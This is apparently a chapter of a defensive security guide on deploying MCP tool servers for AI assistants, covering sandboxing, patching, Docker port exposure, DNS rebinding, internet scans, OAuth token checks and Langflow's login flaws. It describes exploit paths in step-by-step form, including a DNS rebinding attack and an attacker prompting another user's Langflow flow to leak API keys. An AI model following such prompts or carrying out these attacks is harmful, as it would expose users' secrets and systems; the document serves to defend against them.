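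iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* adds an important detail about the laboratory attack. The researcher ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, a companion program that confines Firecracker in case somebody breaks out of the microVM. With the jailer, the intruder would have reached a process with few rights. The jailer can fail as well, and AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reports a flaw in it that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Even so, a virtual machine is a much stronger boundary than a container, because an intruder usually needs a flaw in the small amount of host code that handles guests, whereas any container can call large parts of the shared kernel.

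### Trusted execution environments

While these sandboxes protect the host from the server, a trusted execution environment protects the server from whoever controls the host. Some processors provide one through features such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which isolate a program or virtual machine from the rest of the computer, including the host's operating system and its administrators. With remote attestation, the hardware also produces a signed measurement of the software inside. A client can refuse to connect, or withhold passwords, if the measurement does not match the expected one.

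For the example company, this would keep the cloud provider's staff from reading orders in the server's memory. It would not stop an intruder who exploits a fault in the database server, because the intruder would then be inside the protected area. The Coalition for Secure AI describes this limit and says that some sophisticated physical attacks on the hardware still work. Data on disk and in transit needs its own encryption.

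The protection can also reduce performance. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) tested communication between processes and found that Confidential Containers, an open-source system that runs containers in such environments, had the highest overhead of the systems compared. The paper proposes a faster rival design, so this comparison is not independent. For a company that already trusts its cloud provider with the machine, the ordinary controls are a better place to start.

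### The order database in three configurations

Suppose an intruder finds a fault in the order database server that allows any command to run inside its process. The company might have set up the server in one of three ways:

1. The server runs directly on the host under the root account.
2. The server runs in a Docker container with default settings, as root inside the container.
3. The server runs in a hardened sandbox with gVisor.

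The company could start the hardened version with a command like this:

```bash
docker run --runtime runsc --user 10001:10001 \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 512m --cpus 1 --pids-limit 100 \
  orders-server:2026-12-01
```

The first line selects gVisor (`runsc`) and an unprivileged account. The second makes the file system read-only except for a temporary directory. The third removes all capabilities and stops setuid programs from raising the server's privileges. The fourth limits memory, CPU time and the number of processes. gVisor also applies a seccomp filter to itself. The table shows what the intruder can reach in each case.

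| Target | Root on the host | Default container | Hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, through the server's database account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The database password | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other files on the machine | All | Only directories that the company shares with the container | Same as the default container |
| The server's code | Can change it permanently | Can change it until the company replaces the container | Can change only the running copy in memory |
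| New programs | Can install them and start them at every boot | Can install them inside the container | Can keep scripts in the temporary directory until the server restarts |
| The machine's memory and processor | All | All, because Docker sets no limits by default | Up to the limits |
| Control of the host | Already has it | Needs one suitable flaw in the host's kernel | Needs a flaw in gVisor and usually another in the host |

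Moving the server off the root account brings the biggest improvement, and the hardened settings, which take a single command, add a good deal more. But the first two rows don't change, because the server needs the password and the database connection to do its job, so whoever controls the server has them too. Only a narrower database account can protect the orders. Rules on outgoing traffic would make it harder to send stolen data elsewhere.

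The table assumes that nobody has undone the container's protections. Docker's `--privileged` option removes most of them. Sharing Docker's control socket with a container lets an intruder start new containers with full access to the host. Developers sometimes use these settings to get a program working and then leave them in place.

### Who patches the host, the runtime and the image

Each of the recent flaws was in a particular part of the stack, and the location determined who had to act.

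| Flaw | Faulty part | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| runc flaws, November 2025 | Container runtime | The operator updated runc to 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or a later fixed version |
| Copy Fail, April 2026 | Host kernel | The operator installed the distribution's new kernel and rebooted |
| Januscape, July 2026 | Kernel of the machine that runs virtual machines | The cloud provider patched; an operator with its own virtual machine hosts did so itself |
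| CVE-2026-80521, August 2026 | Host kernel | The operator had to install a fixed kernel and reboot |
| PwnEscape, October 2026 | Kernel of the machine that runs virtual machines | The cloud provider patched where its hosts were affected; an operator with its own hosts patched and rebooted |

A managed service takes over some of these jobs. To fix the runc flaws, AWS put the corrected version into every new task that customers ran through Amazon ECS on Fargate, its managed container service. Customers who used Fargate through Kubernetes had to delete their running containers to get the fix, and customers with their own Amazon Linux machines had to update runc themselves.

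A kernel fix reaches operators only after their distribution has packaged it. On 30 April 2026, the day after researchers disclosed Copy Fail, CERT-EU (2026) listed no fix for Ubuntu 20.04 to 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023 or SUSE Linux Enterprise. The kernel's maintainers published a fix for the socket flaw, CVE-2026-80521, on 6 August, but Ubuntu had not shipped it by 23 September, when exploit code was already public. Operators can sometimes reduce the risk while they wait. Against Copy Fail, they could disable the faulty kernel module or update Docker's engine, which needed only a restart of Docker. Neither DepthFirst nor Ubuntu had published a workaround for the socket flaw, but operators could move to microVMs or apply the maintainers' patch.

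Automatic updates install a kernel fix within 24 hours of its release, but the machine keeps running the old kernel until somebody reboots it, according to Ubuntu's *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*. The command `uname -r` shows which kernel is running. The example company should plan regular reboots, which interrupt the staff assistant for a minute or two unless a second copy of the server takes over. It should also test updates before installing them. Ubuntu's fix for the runc flaws broke something else in runc, according to Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* (2025), and a corrected version followed on 24 November 2025.

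The image needs its own updates. It contains copies of system libraries, a language runtime such as Python, and the tool server itself, which all stay at the versions they had when the image was built. Updating the host doesn't change these copies, and neither does restarting the container. To fix a flaw in a library, someone has to rebuild the image on an updated base and replace the running container. But the image contains no kernel, so rebuilding it would not have fixed any of the five flaws in the table.

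Companies often leave images outdated because they split this work between teams. A platform team patches the host and considers the job done. The developers who built the image have moved on to another project, and nobody rebuilds it. After a year, the server may be running on a patched kernel with a year's worth of known flaws in its libraries. The inventory that the NSA recommends would reveal the problem if it records the date of each image. A vulnerability scan of the host may miss it unless the scan also covers the contents of images.

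The example company can close the gap by making one named person responsible for the image and rebuilding it automatically, perhaps every week, on the latest version of its base image. If it uses the outside developer's ready-made image, it has to wait for that developer to rebuild. Building its own image from the published source code avoids that wait for library fixes, but the company then has to notice when a rebuild fails.

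## Network settings and who can reach the server

The hardened `docker run` command for the order database server doesn't open a network port, so the staff assistant, which runs on another machine, can't connect. Someone at the company has to open one, and how they do it determines whether one machine, the whole office or the internet can reach the server.

### Listening addresses

A program that accepts connections listens on an address and a port, which is a number that distinguishes the services on one machine. Most machines have several addresses, and a setting in the program determines which it listens on.

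| Setting | Who can connect if no firewall intervenes |
|---|---|
| `127.0.0.1` (loopback, also called localhost) | Programs on the same machine |
| A private address, such as `10.0.0.5` | Machines on the same internal network, and any that have a route into it, for example through a VPN |
| A public address | Anyone on the internet |
| `0.0.0.0` | Anyone who can reach any of the machine's IPv4 addresses |

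The last setting, `0.0.0.0`, causes the most trouble because its effect depends on the machine. On a laptop behind a home router, it opens the server to other devices on the same Wi-Fi, but on a rented machine with a public address, it opens the server to the internet. A developer can therefore test a server safely at home, then expose it to the internet by copying the same settings to the cloud.

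Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) recommends that local servers listen only on loopback, but many don't. A June 2025 study by the security company Backslash found hundreds of about 7,000 servers open to anyone on the same local network, according to *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026). OpenClaw, a popular self-hosted AI agent, listened on `0.0.0.0` by default, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*.

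The order database server has to accept connections from the staff assistant's machine, so it can't listen only on loopback. The best choice is for it to listen on its private address, with a cloud firewall rule that admits only that machine.

### Published container ports

A container has its own loopback address, which other machines and even the host can't reach. A server in a container therefore usually listens on `0.0.0.0` inside it, which is normal. Its exposure then depends on how the operator publishes the port, meaning how Docker connects a port on the host to one in the container:

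```bash
docker run -p 8080:8000 ...             # every address of the host
docker run -p 127.0.0.1:8080:8000 ...   # the host itself only
docker run -p 10.0.0.5:8080:8000 ...    # the host's private address
```

The first form is the shortest and the most common in tutorials. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls it "insecure by default" because it makes the port available to the outside world.

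The host's firewall may not block such a port, even when it is set to refuse all incoming connections. Virtua Cloud's *Fix Docker Bypassing UFW*, a tutorial from a hosting company, explains why this happens with ufw, a firewall tool that many people use on Ubuntu. Docker adds a rule that redirects packets for the published port to the container. Linux then handles them as traffic to pass on, so they never reach ufw's rule, which covers only traffic for the host itself. Because `ufw status` still lists the port as blocked, the tutorial tests each remedy by scanning the port from another machine.

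Publishing the port on a specific address solves most of the problem. An operator who needs finer rules can put them in `DOCKER-USER`, a list Docker provides for this purpose. A cloud provider's firewall is a good second barrier because it filters traffic before it reaches the machine, and Docker can't change its rules.

A few exceptions matter in practice:

- Before version 28.0.0 of Docker, other machines on the same network switch could reach ports published on loopback.
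- If the host forwards traffic between networks, machines on one network may reach a port published on the host's address in another.
- Services in Docker Swarm, Docker's tool for running containers across several machines, always listen on `0.0.0.0`, even if the operator has changed the default address.
- With host networking, a mode in which the container shares the host's addresses, Docker adds no firewall rules, according to Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls*. The server's own listening address then matters again, and ufw works as expected.

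### DNS rebinding and the MCP Inspector flaw

Listening on loopback keeps other machines out, but the user's browser runs on the same machine, and it executes code from every site the user visits. Browsers normally stop a page from reading responses from a different site. They identify a site by its name, not its numerical address, and an attacker who owns a name can change the address behind it. This attack is called DNS rebinding, after the system that translates names into addresses:

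1. A developer with a tool server on a laptop visits the attacker's page. The browser looks up the site's name, gets the attacker's public address and loads the page with its script.
2. The attacker changes the DNS record so that the same name now leads to `127.0.0.1`.
3. The script sends another request to that name. The browser looks it up again and connects to the developer's own machine.
4. Since the name hasn't changed, the browser treats the tool server as part of the attacker's site. The script can call tools and read the results, unless the server requires a login.

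The server can detect the attack from two headers that the browser adds to the request. `Host` contains the name that the browser used to reach the server, and `Origin` contains the site whose page sent the request. Both contain the attacker's domain here, and a script can't change them. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to check `Origin` on every connection and reject requests where it is wrong. It doesn't require them to check `Host`, but doing so is useful because browsers leave `Origin` out of some requests. Neither check replaces a login, since an attacker's own program can put anything in these headers.

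Until June 2025, a web page could use MCP Inspector, the MCP project's tool for testing servers, to run commands with the developer's rights. Inspector consists of a web interface and a proxy that runs commands to start tool servers over stdio. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, there was no authentication between the two parts, so any web page that could send the proxy a request could make it run commands.

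*Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10. DNS rebinding was one way to exploit it. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* explains a simpler way, in which a malicious page's script sent its request directly to the proxy at `0.0.0.0`. Tenable, a security company that also found the flaw, notes that a visit to a malicious site was enough to compromise a workstation. People were downloading MCP Inspector over 38,000 times a week.

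The maintainers learned of the flaw in April 2025 and fixed it on 13 June with version 0.14.1, according to The Hacker News (2025). That version requires a session token, a secret that an outside page doesn't have, and checks both headers. The token is the stronger protection because it also stops attackers who don't use a browser.

The SDKs had a related weakness. They could protect a server against DNS rebinding, or left the check to the developer, but didn't do it by default. Their maintainers have since changed this:

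| SDK | First version with the fix | Default behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1.23.0 | Protection is on if the server's configured address is `127.0.0.1` or `localhost` |
| TypeScript | 1.24.0 | The maintainers corrected the same insecure default |
| Rust | 1.4.0 (April 2026) | The server refuses any `Host` other than `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` or `::1` |

The Python details come from GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025), which adds that the automatic protection covers only servers built with FastMCP, the SDK's simpler interface. Developers who use the lower-level parts must configure the protection themselves. The Rust details come from Mondoo's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx*.

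These defaults suit a developer's laptop better than a company server. A Python server in a container usually listens on `0.0.0.0`, so the automatic protection stays off. A Rust server, by contrast, refuses legitimate clients that connect through a name such as `orders.example.internal` until the operator adds that name to the list. A hurried operator may turn the check off instead.

The order database server needs the check even though it isn't on the internet. An attacker can point a domain at `10.0.0.5` as easily as at `127.0.0.1`, and an employee's browser inside the company network may reach that address. Requiring a login would stop the attack. Accepting only encrypted connections would also stop it, because the browser would reject the server's certificate for not matching the attacker's domain.

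### What internet scans have found

Headlines about exposed AI servers often treat three different findings as one. A server is reachable if a scanner gets a valid reply from it. It is unauthenticated if the scanner can use its tools without logging in. It is exploitable if an attacker could do harm through a flaw in it or through a tool that is dangerous by design. An unauthenticated weather server may be harmless, and a server that requires a login may still be exploitable if the login is flawed.

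The largest of the three main scans is Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026). Censys, a company that continuously maps the internet, asked each server for a list of its tools but never ran any. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, studied a smaller set of servers and also recorded the type of login each one used. They found 28,715 candidates through two search engines for internet-connected devices and kept those that completed an MCP handshake. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found servers through eleven sources and sent them test attacks, such as harmless database injections.

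| Scan | Date | Reachable | Unauthenticated | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | April 2026 | 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses | No separate count, but 11,379 services listed at least one tool | Not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 servers | 3,233 (41%) | Not tested among the servers without a login |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 servers over four scans | 106 of 464 in one scan (23%) | 68 confirmed flaws across 414 tested servers |

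The last two scans suggest that between a quarter and two-fifths of MCP servers on the internet have no login. Their results probably differ because they used different methods to find servers. Padilla relied partly on public registries and package listings, which contain more products meant for outside users.

Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lack OAuth, the login standard that MCP uses. Servers can also require a fixed token or an API key, as 29% of those in the study by Zhou and colleagues did, so Padilla's figure is not a count of open servers, although the paper sometimes calls servers without OAuth "unauthenticated".

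The share of exploitable servers is harder to estimate. Padilla confirmed 68 flaws, so at most 16% of the tested servers had a confirmed flaw. But the tests could have missed some, and certain servers can be exploited without a flaw. Censys counted 687 services that offer control of the underlying system, and about 90 with tools named `run_command` or something similar. If such a tool works without a login, anyone can run commands on the machine. Padilla also reports 687 shell-execution tools, but it is safer not to count this as independent confirmation because the number is identical to Censys' even though the servers were different.

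Many of the servers probably contain nothing valuable. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the unauthenticated servers and found mostly tests and demonstrations. Censys found apparent API keys under the name "prod-corp-mcp-server" and concluded that it was most likely a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers. But one server in Zhou and colleagues' sample, which its owner had intended for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

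The scans are also weak evidence of growth. Censys had more than 21,000 servers in its data by 6 May, eight days after the April count, but it had only started scanning for them on 24 April, so much of the increase came from finding servers that already existed. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* reported in January 2026 that an earlier scan had found 1,862 servers without a login. None of these scans can detect stdio servers or servers on private networks.

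Counts for other AI software are larger but cover only the first of the three findings. Censys (2026) found one of 43 AI tools on over 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, a vendor of privacy software, counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which 2% had an HTTP login. The rest may have had another kind of login. SecurityScorecard, which rates firms' security, separated exposed systems from those open to takeover in its study of OpenClaw. It found control panels on 28,663 addresses and judged 12,812 instances open to remote takeover.

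Operators should assume that attackers will find an open tool server, although exposure doesn't always lead to an attack. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) reports that GreyNoise, a company that records malicious internet traffic, set up MCP honeypots and saw no attacks specific to MCP. That was in November 2025, before the large scans showed how easy these servers are to find. Attackers have since exploited, without logging in, a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway for language models.

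### Encryption and reverse proxies

Without encryption, anyone on the path between the staff assistant and the tool server can read the orders and copy the access token sent with each request. The usual protection is TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS addresses. The NSA warns that MCP relies on TLS but cannot enforce it or check that it is in use. A server without TLS works just as well in daily use, so its absence may go unnoticed.

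Many operators put a reverse proxy in front of the tool server. The proxy holds the TLS certificate and can check logins or limit the number of calls before forwarding requests. At the example company, the proxy could listen on the machine's private address while Docker publishes the tool server on loopback only. If the proxy were on another machine, its connection to the tool server would need its own encryption.

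The NSA suggests including a digital signature and an expiry time in sensitive messages. This protects a message even after TLS ends at the proxy, and stops an attacker from replaying an old request. It requires extra code at both ends, which is hard to justify for a server with one client on the same private network.

The July 2026 version of MCP makes proxies more useful because they can filter calls by the tool name in the headers. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that a server can also mark certain inputs for the client to copy into headers. If a tool has an input for the sales region, a proxy could limit a team to its own region. It couldn't filter free-form SQL queries by region this way.

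A proxy that filters tool calls by name should list the tools it allows rather than the ones it forbids. MCP lets clients encode a tool's name in Base64, which writes data as plain text, when the name contains unusual characters. The server decodes the name before checking it against the message body. A proxy that only looks for the literal name `delete_order` could miss the encoded form and let the call through, while one with a list of allowed names would reject it.

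### Segmentation and outbound filtering

Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them. The NSA advises grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that a tool for public weather data isn't in the same zone as one for health records. In the example company, the order database should accept connections only from the tool server's machine, and the tool server should accept them only from the staff assistant's machine. Containers should be separated in the same way, because Docker lets containers on the same network reach all of each other's ports, including unpublished ones. An intruder in another container on that network could call the tool server directly.

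Outbound filtering restricts which connections the server can open. By default, a container can connect to any address on the internet, which helps an intruder send out stolen data or download more tools. The order database server needs to reach only its database and perhaps a DNS service, so the company can block everything else. The same rules limit server-side request forgery, in which a caller tricks a tool into contacting an internal address.

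For tools that call outside services, the NSA recommends a filtering outgoing proxy, such as Squid or tinyproxy, that allows specific web addresses and methods. A tool that checks parcel deliveries might be allowed to read one page of the carrier's site but not to upload anything. The proxy can enforce rules this specific on encrypted traffic only if it decrypts the traffic, which many companies avoid. Otherwise it can identify the site but not the page. The firewall must also block direct connections, because an intruder's program can ignore the proxy.

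Docker replaces a container's address with the host's on outgoing connections, so a firewall elsewhere on the network can't distinguish the tool server's traffic from that of other containers on the same machine. The company can apply these rules to the tool server alone by filtering on the host or giving the tool server its own machine.

Outbound filtering has one large gap. A caller who gets past the login, or reaches a server without one, receives the orders in the tool's normal response. The caller opened the connection, so the outbound rules don't block the response.

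### Who owns each setting, and how servers go unnoticed

In most companies, no single person controls all of these settings:

| Setting | Usual owner | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Listening address | The server's author chooses the default, and a developer may change it | `0.0.0.0` remains from a test |
| Published port | Whoever writes the container's start command | The short form opens every address |
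| `Host` and `Origin` checks | The developer | The automatic protection is off in a container |
| Host firewall | The operations team | Docker's rules take effect first |
| Cloud firewall | The network team | A broad rule opened for a test stays in place |
| Certificate and reverse proxy | The platform team | The server's own port remains open, so callers can bypass the proxy |
| Outbound rules | The network team | Nobody has told the team what the server needs |

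The most common failure spans several rows. A developer sets up a server for a trial, with no login and a wide-open port, and colleagues find it useful. Someone connects it to real data, but nobody registers it or reviews the settings because it was never formally deployed. The network team can't write rules for a service it doesn't know about. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that a company later repurposes to process data about its users or assets.

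A developer can make a server reachable through a tunnel even if the company's firewall blocks incoming traffic. A program on the developer's laptop connects outward to a relay service, which sends visitors back through that connection. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found servers behind consumer tunnels among 15,465 publicly listed ones. Censys found one that apparently ran on somebody's personal Mac and offered a full command shell and clipboard access.

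The NSA recommends regular network scans to find unnoticed servers. It names several tools, including MCP Scanner and Ramparts, and advises looking for servers that have no login, have known flaws or outdated versions, were never approved, or have unrestricted internet connections. Because tool servers may change ports, it also recommends comparing each scan with the previous one.

A company looking for its own servers should scan every name in its DNS records as well as its numerical addresses. In Censys' data, 38.5% of the services answered only when the scanner used the right hostname, so a scan of numerical addresses alone could miss many of them. Three days after one of Padilla's scans, 41.6% of the servers had disappeared, which suggests that a monthly scan would miss many short-lived ones. Only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla rated most dangerous had disappeared.

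The example company needs to scan its network from inside, to see what an employee or an intruder could reach, and from outside, to see what everyone else can. It should repeat both scans after every change to a container's start command or a firewall rule. Neither scan will find stdio servers or servers that listen only on loopback, so the company has to check the laptops directly for those.

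## Login, default settings and patches in server software

A firewall can limit the order database server to calls from the staff assistant's machine, but it can't tell apart the employees who use the assistant. The server software has to do that. When a user logs in, a login service issues an access token, a string that the client sends with each request. Before running a tool, the server software must determine who is calling, whether the token is meant for this server, what the caller may do, and which saved data belongs to the caller.

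### What the MCP specification requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes logins optional. HTTP servers that have them should follow a set of rules based on OAuth, but this is only a recommendation, so a server that uses a fixed API key can also conform. Stdio servers should skip OAuth and take their credentials from the environment, such as from variables set when the process starts.

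In OAuth, an authorization server logs people in and issues the tokens. At the example company, the identity vendor runs it. An employee's first question then goes through these steps:

1. The assistant sends the tool server a request without a token.
2. The tool server refuses with HTTP status 401 and says where to find the name of its authorization server. It should also list the scopes that the request needs. A scope is a named permission, such as `orders:read`.
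3. The assistant opens the login page in the employee's browser. Its request names the tool server that will receive the token.
4. The employee logs in and approves the access. The authorization server sends back a one-time code, which the assistant exchanges for a token.
5. The assistant repeats its original request with the token attached, and attaches it to every later request too.

The table shows how far the rules go for a server that uses this kind of login.

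| Matter | Required | Recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the token | In a header of every HTTP request, never in the web address | |
| Intended server | The tool server must reject tokens meant for another service | |
| Token lifetime | The tool server must refuse expired tokens | Authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens |
| Permissions | A broad scope must count as including the narrower ones | The operator or author chooses the scopes; MCP defines no roles |
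| State between calls | Knowing a state identifier must not count as a login | Servers should tie each identifier to a user |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) doesn't specify a lifetime for "short-lived" tokens. The authorization server sets the lifetime, so the example company has to choose it in the identity vendor's settings. A stolen token works until it expires or somebody revokes it, so an hour is much better than a month.

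### Tokens meant for other services

The example company's identity vendor also issues tokens for email, payroll and a lunch-ordering app, all with the vendor's valid signature. If the order database server checked only the signature, anyone who stole a token from the lunch app could use it to read orders.

The server therefore has to check the token's audience, which is the service it is for. The contents of a token for the order database server might look like this:

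```json
{"iss": "https://login.example.com",
 "sub": "employee-4821",
 "aud": "https://orders.example.internal/mcp",
 "scope": "orders:read",
 "exp": 1796475600}
```

The fields give the issuer, the employee, the audience, the permissions and the expiry time. A token from the lunch app would have a different `aud` value, so the server would reject it with status 401.

This check depends on the authorization server. MCP clients must name the intended server when they request a token, but some authorization servers don't use that information and issue tokens without a specific audience. The tool server must then confirm in another way that the token is meant for it, or reject it. A developer who finds that every login fails may be tempted to switch off the check. Before buying an identity service, the company should find out whether the service supports resource indicators, the OAuth feature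 that ties a token to one server.

MCP also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to another system. A server that calls another system needs a separate token for it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the other system may treat a forwarded token as already checked by the tool server, its logs may show the wrong source for the request, and a thief could use the tool server as a relay for stolen tokens.

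### Permissions and separation between users

A valid token identifies the caller, but the server must still check what the caller may do. If the token lacks a scope the tool needs, the server should respond with status 403 and name the missing scope. The client can then ask the user to approve it. This lets an employee start with `orders:read` and approve `orders:write` only when a task requires it.

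If the server doesn't specify the scopes in its first refusal, clients request every scope it advertises. A server that advertises `orders:admin` may then issue administrator tokens to people who only want to count late shipments. Model Context Protocol recommends advertising only the basic scopes.

Scopes are also too coarse for many business rules. `orders:read` doesn't specify which region's orders a clerk may see, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation lists relying on scopes alone as a common mistake. The NSA found in May 2026 that many implementations with logins still had no role-based rules, which could, for example, let one group read records and another delete them. It also criticised MCP for having no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. The tool server's author or the operator has to build such rules.

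None of this works unless the server can identify the employee making each request. If the staff assistant logs in with its own account, the server attributes every request to the assistant. The company's programmers have to make the assistant obtain a token for each employee.

The server must also keep each user's saved work separate. For work saved between calls, such as a half-finished report, the Model Context Protocol recommends using a random identifier and storing it with the user ID from the token, as `<user_id>:<handle>`. A colleague who guesses the identifier still cannot access the work, because their token has a different user ID.

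Older servers need the same protection for session identifiers. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* for version 2025-11-25 describes an attack on operators who run several copies of a server with a shared message queue. An attacker who knows a session identifier sends a malicious message to one copy. Another copy picks it up from the queue and delivers it to the victim's client, which may act on it.

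Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes a missing ownership check in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Any logged-in user could run another user's workflow, called a flow, by supplying its ID. Flows often contain passwords and API keys, and in June 2026 the security company Sysdig observed an attacker running another user's flow with a prompt to leak its API keys. The flaw gave an attacker little on a server with one user, but on a shared server it let customers reach each other's secrets even when the operator ran each customer's code in a separate sandbox.

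### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow can also offer tools over MCP, and its login flaws are the best-documented case of a bad default in this kind of software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, summarises the bulletin that IBM, its maker, published on 28 October 2026. It covers four flaws in Langflow's own code:

| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | Does the attacker need an account? | What the attacker can do |
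|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No | Get around security checks because of faulty authentication |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No | Run any code on the server |
| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | Yes, with few rights | Make Langflow's built-in assistant write and submit a component that contains system commands |
| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | Yes | Obtain poorly protected credentials |

Versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 are vulnerable. Version 1.13.0 fixes the problem, and IBM gives no workaround. According to The Hacker News, which Cornelißen cites, one of the two critical flaws can be exploited through the listing of MCP tools, and the other is an incomplete fix to the check on automatic login. By 3 November, a public module for Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, could exploit the authentication flaw to list a server's MCP tools, but it didn't run code. Nobody had reported real attacks on the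 new flaws by then.

When automatic login is on, Langflow gives every visitor superuser (full administrator) rights without a password. This suits someone trying the program on a laptop, but the setting was on by default, and people put Langflow on company networks and the internet without changing it.

IBM had described the danger in earlier bulletins. According to the one on CVE-2026-9103, anyone who could reach the server could get a superuser token valid for 365 days. Langflow also let pages from any other website make requests with the user's credentials, so a malicious page could steal a token through an employee's browser. A second bulletin, on CVE-2026-9198, described how an attacker could then take control of the machine. IBM found that Langflow's function for checking a user's Python code executed parts of that code. An attacker could get a token from the automatic login and then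 submit malicious code for checking. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9198* (2026) lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as vulnerable.

A Langflow installation could remain exposed even after its operator switched automatic login off. *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* describes a superuser account that Langflow created with the same name and password on every installation. Switching automatic login off was supposed to remove the account, but Langflow kept it if it had a recorded last login. Normal use of automatic login recorded one, so the account usually remained. On 14 July 2026, IBM (2026) announced a fix for hard-coded credentials in version 1.10.2.

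On 21 August, IBM (2026) told operators to upgrade to version 1.11.2 for further fixes, and a week later it recommended 1.11.3 in two more bulletins. One of these covers a code injection flaw, rated 8.8, that an attacker could exploit with only an ordinary account (IBM, 2026). An operator who followed these bulletins and October's had to upgrade four times in three and a half months. The Hacker News found that automatic login was still on by default in version 1.12.8.

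IBM tells operators without a password to convert their account to password login before upgrading to Langflow 1.13.0, which suggests that the new version won't let them in otherwise. Cornelißen also recommends first backing up the database, the secret key and uploaded files. Operators who can't log in after the upgrade shouldn't delete and reinstall Langflow, because they may lose their flows. Operators whose server was open to the internet should assume that attackers have its stored API keys and replace them. They should also check that old login tokens no longer work, since a thief could otherwise keep using a token that lasts 365 days.

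### The maintainers' failures and the operators'

Some of these failures were beyond an operator's control, though an operator could often have limited the damage.

| Failure | Whose failure | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic login was on by default | Maintainers | Switch it off before connecting the server to a network |
| The default account survived when operators switched automatic login off | Maintainers | Put a reverse proxy with its own login in front |
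| The code checker executed code | Maintainers | Run Langflow in a sandbox with few secrets |
| A fix to the login check was incomplete | Maintainers | Keep the proxy after upgrading |
| The server accepted connections from the whole internet | Operator | Restrict access to known machines |
| Nobody installed a published fix | Operator | Make one person responsible for reading bulletins |
| Stored keys stayed the same after an exposure | Operator | Replace them |

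Tenable's *Langflow Unauthenticated Access* (April 2026) advised operators to turn off automatic login, set their own superuser password, and use a reverse proxy that requires a login. An operator who only turned off automatic login could still have had the default account, which became public knowledge three months later. The proxy would have kept strangers from reaching either the account or the automatic login. This is a strong argument for putting a second login in front of software whose own login has failed before.

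A default matters more than an ordinary setting because it affects the people who know least about the program. Maintainers can protect all of them with one change. Otherwise, each operator has to find the setting. Langflow also has a good default. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* on password guessing, it allows five login attempts per minute from each address unless an administrator turns the limit off. If an administrator does that and an attacker then guesses a password through rapid attempts, most of the fault is the operator's.

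The example company should test its server's login after installation and after every upgrade. It can send one request without a token, one with an expired token, one with a valid token for another service and one with a token that lacks the required scope. The server should reject all four. The test takes a few minutes and would reveal most missing checks, although it wouldn't have found Langflow's hidden account.

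### From a report to a patched server

A fix for server software usually passes through six stages:

1. **Report.** A researcher tells the maintainers about the flaw in private.
2. **Upstream fix.** The maintainers correct the source code.
3. **Advisory.** They publish a description of the flaw and the versions that have it.
4. **Rebuilt package.** Somebody builds a package or container image from the corrected code.
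5. **Test.** The operator checks that the new version works with its own tools and data.
6. **Deployment.** The operator replaces the running server.

Sometimes the advisory comes out before a usable package, which is worse for operators. This happened with another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33017, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). The researcher Aviral Srivastava reported the flaw on 26 February 2026, and the advisory came out 19 days later, on 17 March. Only a development version contained the fix then.

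The operators couldn't solve the problem by requiring a login, because the flaw was in a function designed to let anyone run public flows without one. The function also accepted a replacement flow from the caller and ran any code inside it. Srivastava said that the maintainers had to remove this input. Until operators could upgrade to version 1.9.0, their best option was to block the function's address, for example at a reverse proxy.

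The timing was better in October, when version 1.13.0 was on GitHub on the 22nd, six days before IBM's bulletin. Operators who upgraded promptly had the fix before the flaws were publicly described. But an attacker could compare the new code with the old and work out the flaws while operators who had not upgraded had no warning.

### How quickly attackers use published flaws

Attackers began scanning for servers with the March flaw about 20 hours after the advisory, according to Sysdig's timeline in Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*. They were exploiting it within 21 hours and collecting files containing passwords and data after 24. No exploit code was public at the time. The attackers apparently worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable function and explained its flaw.

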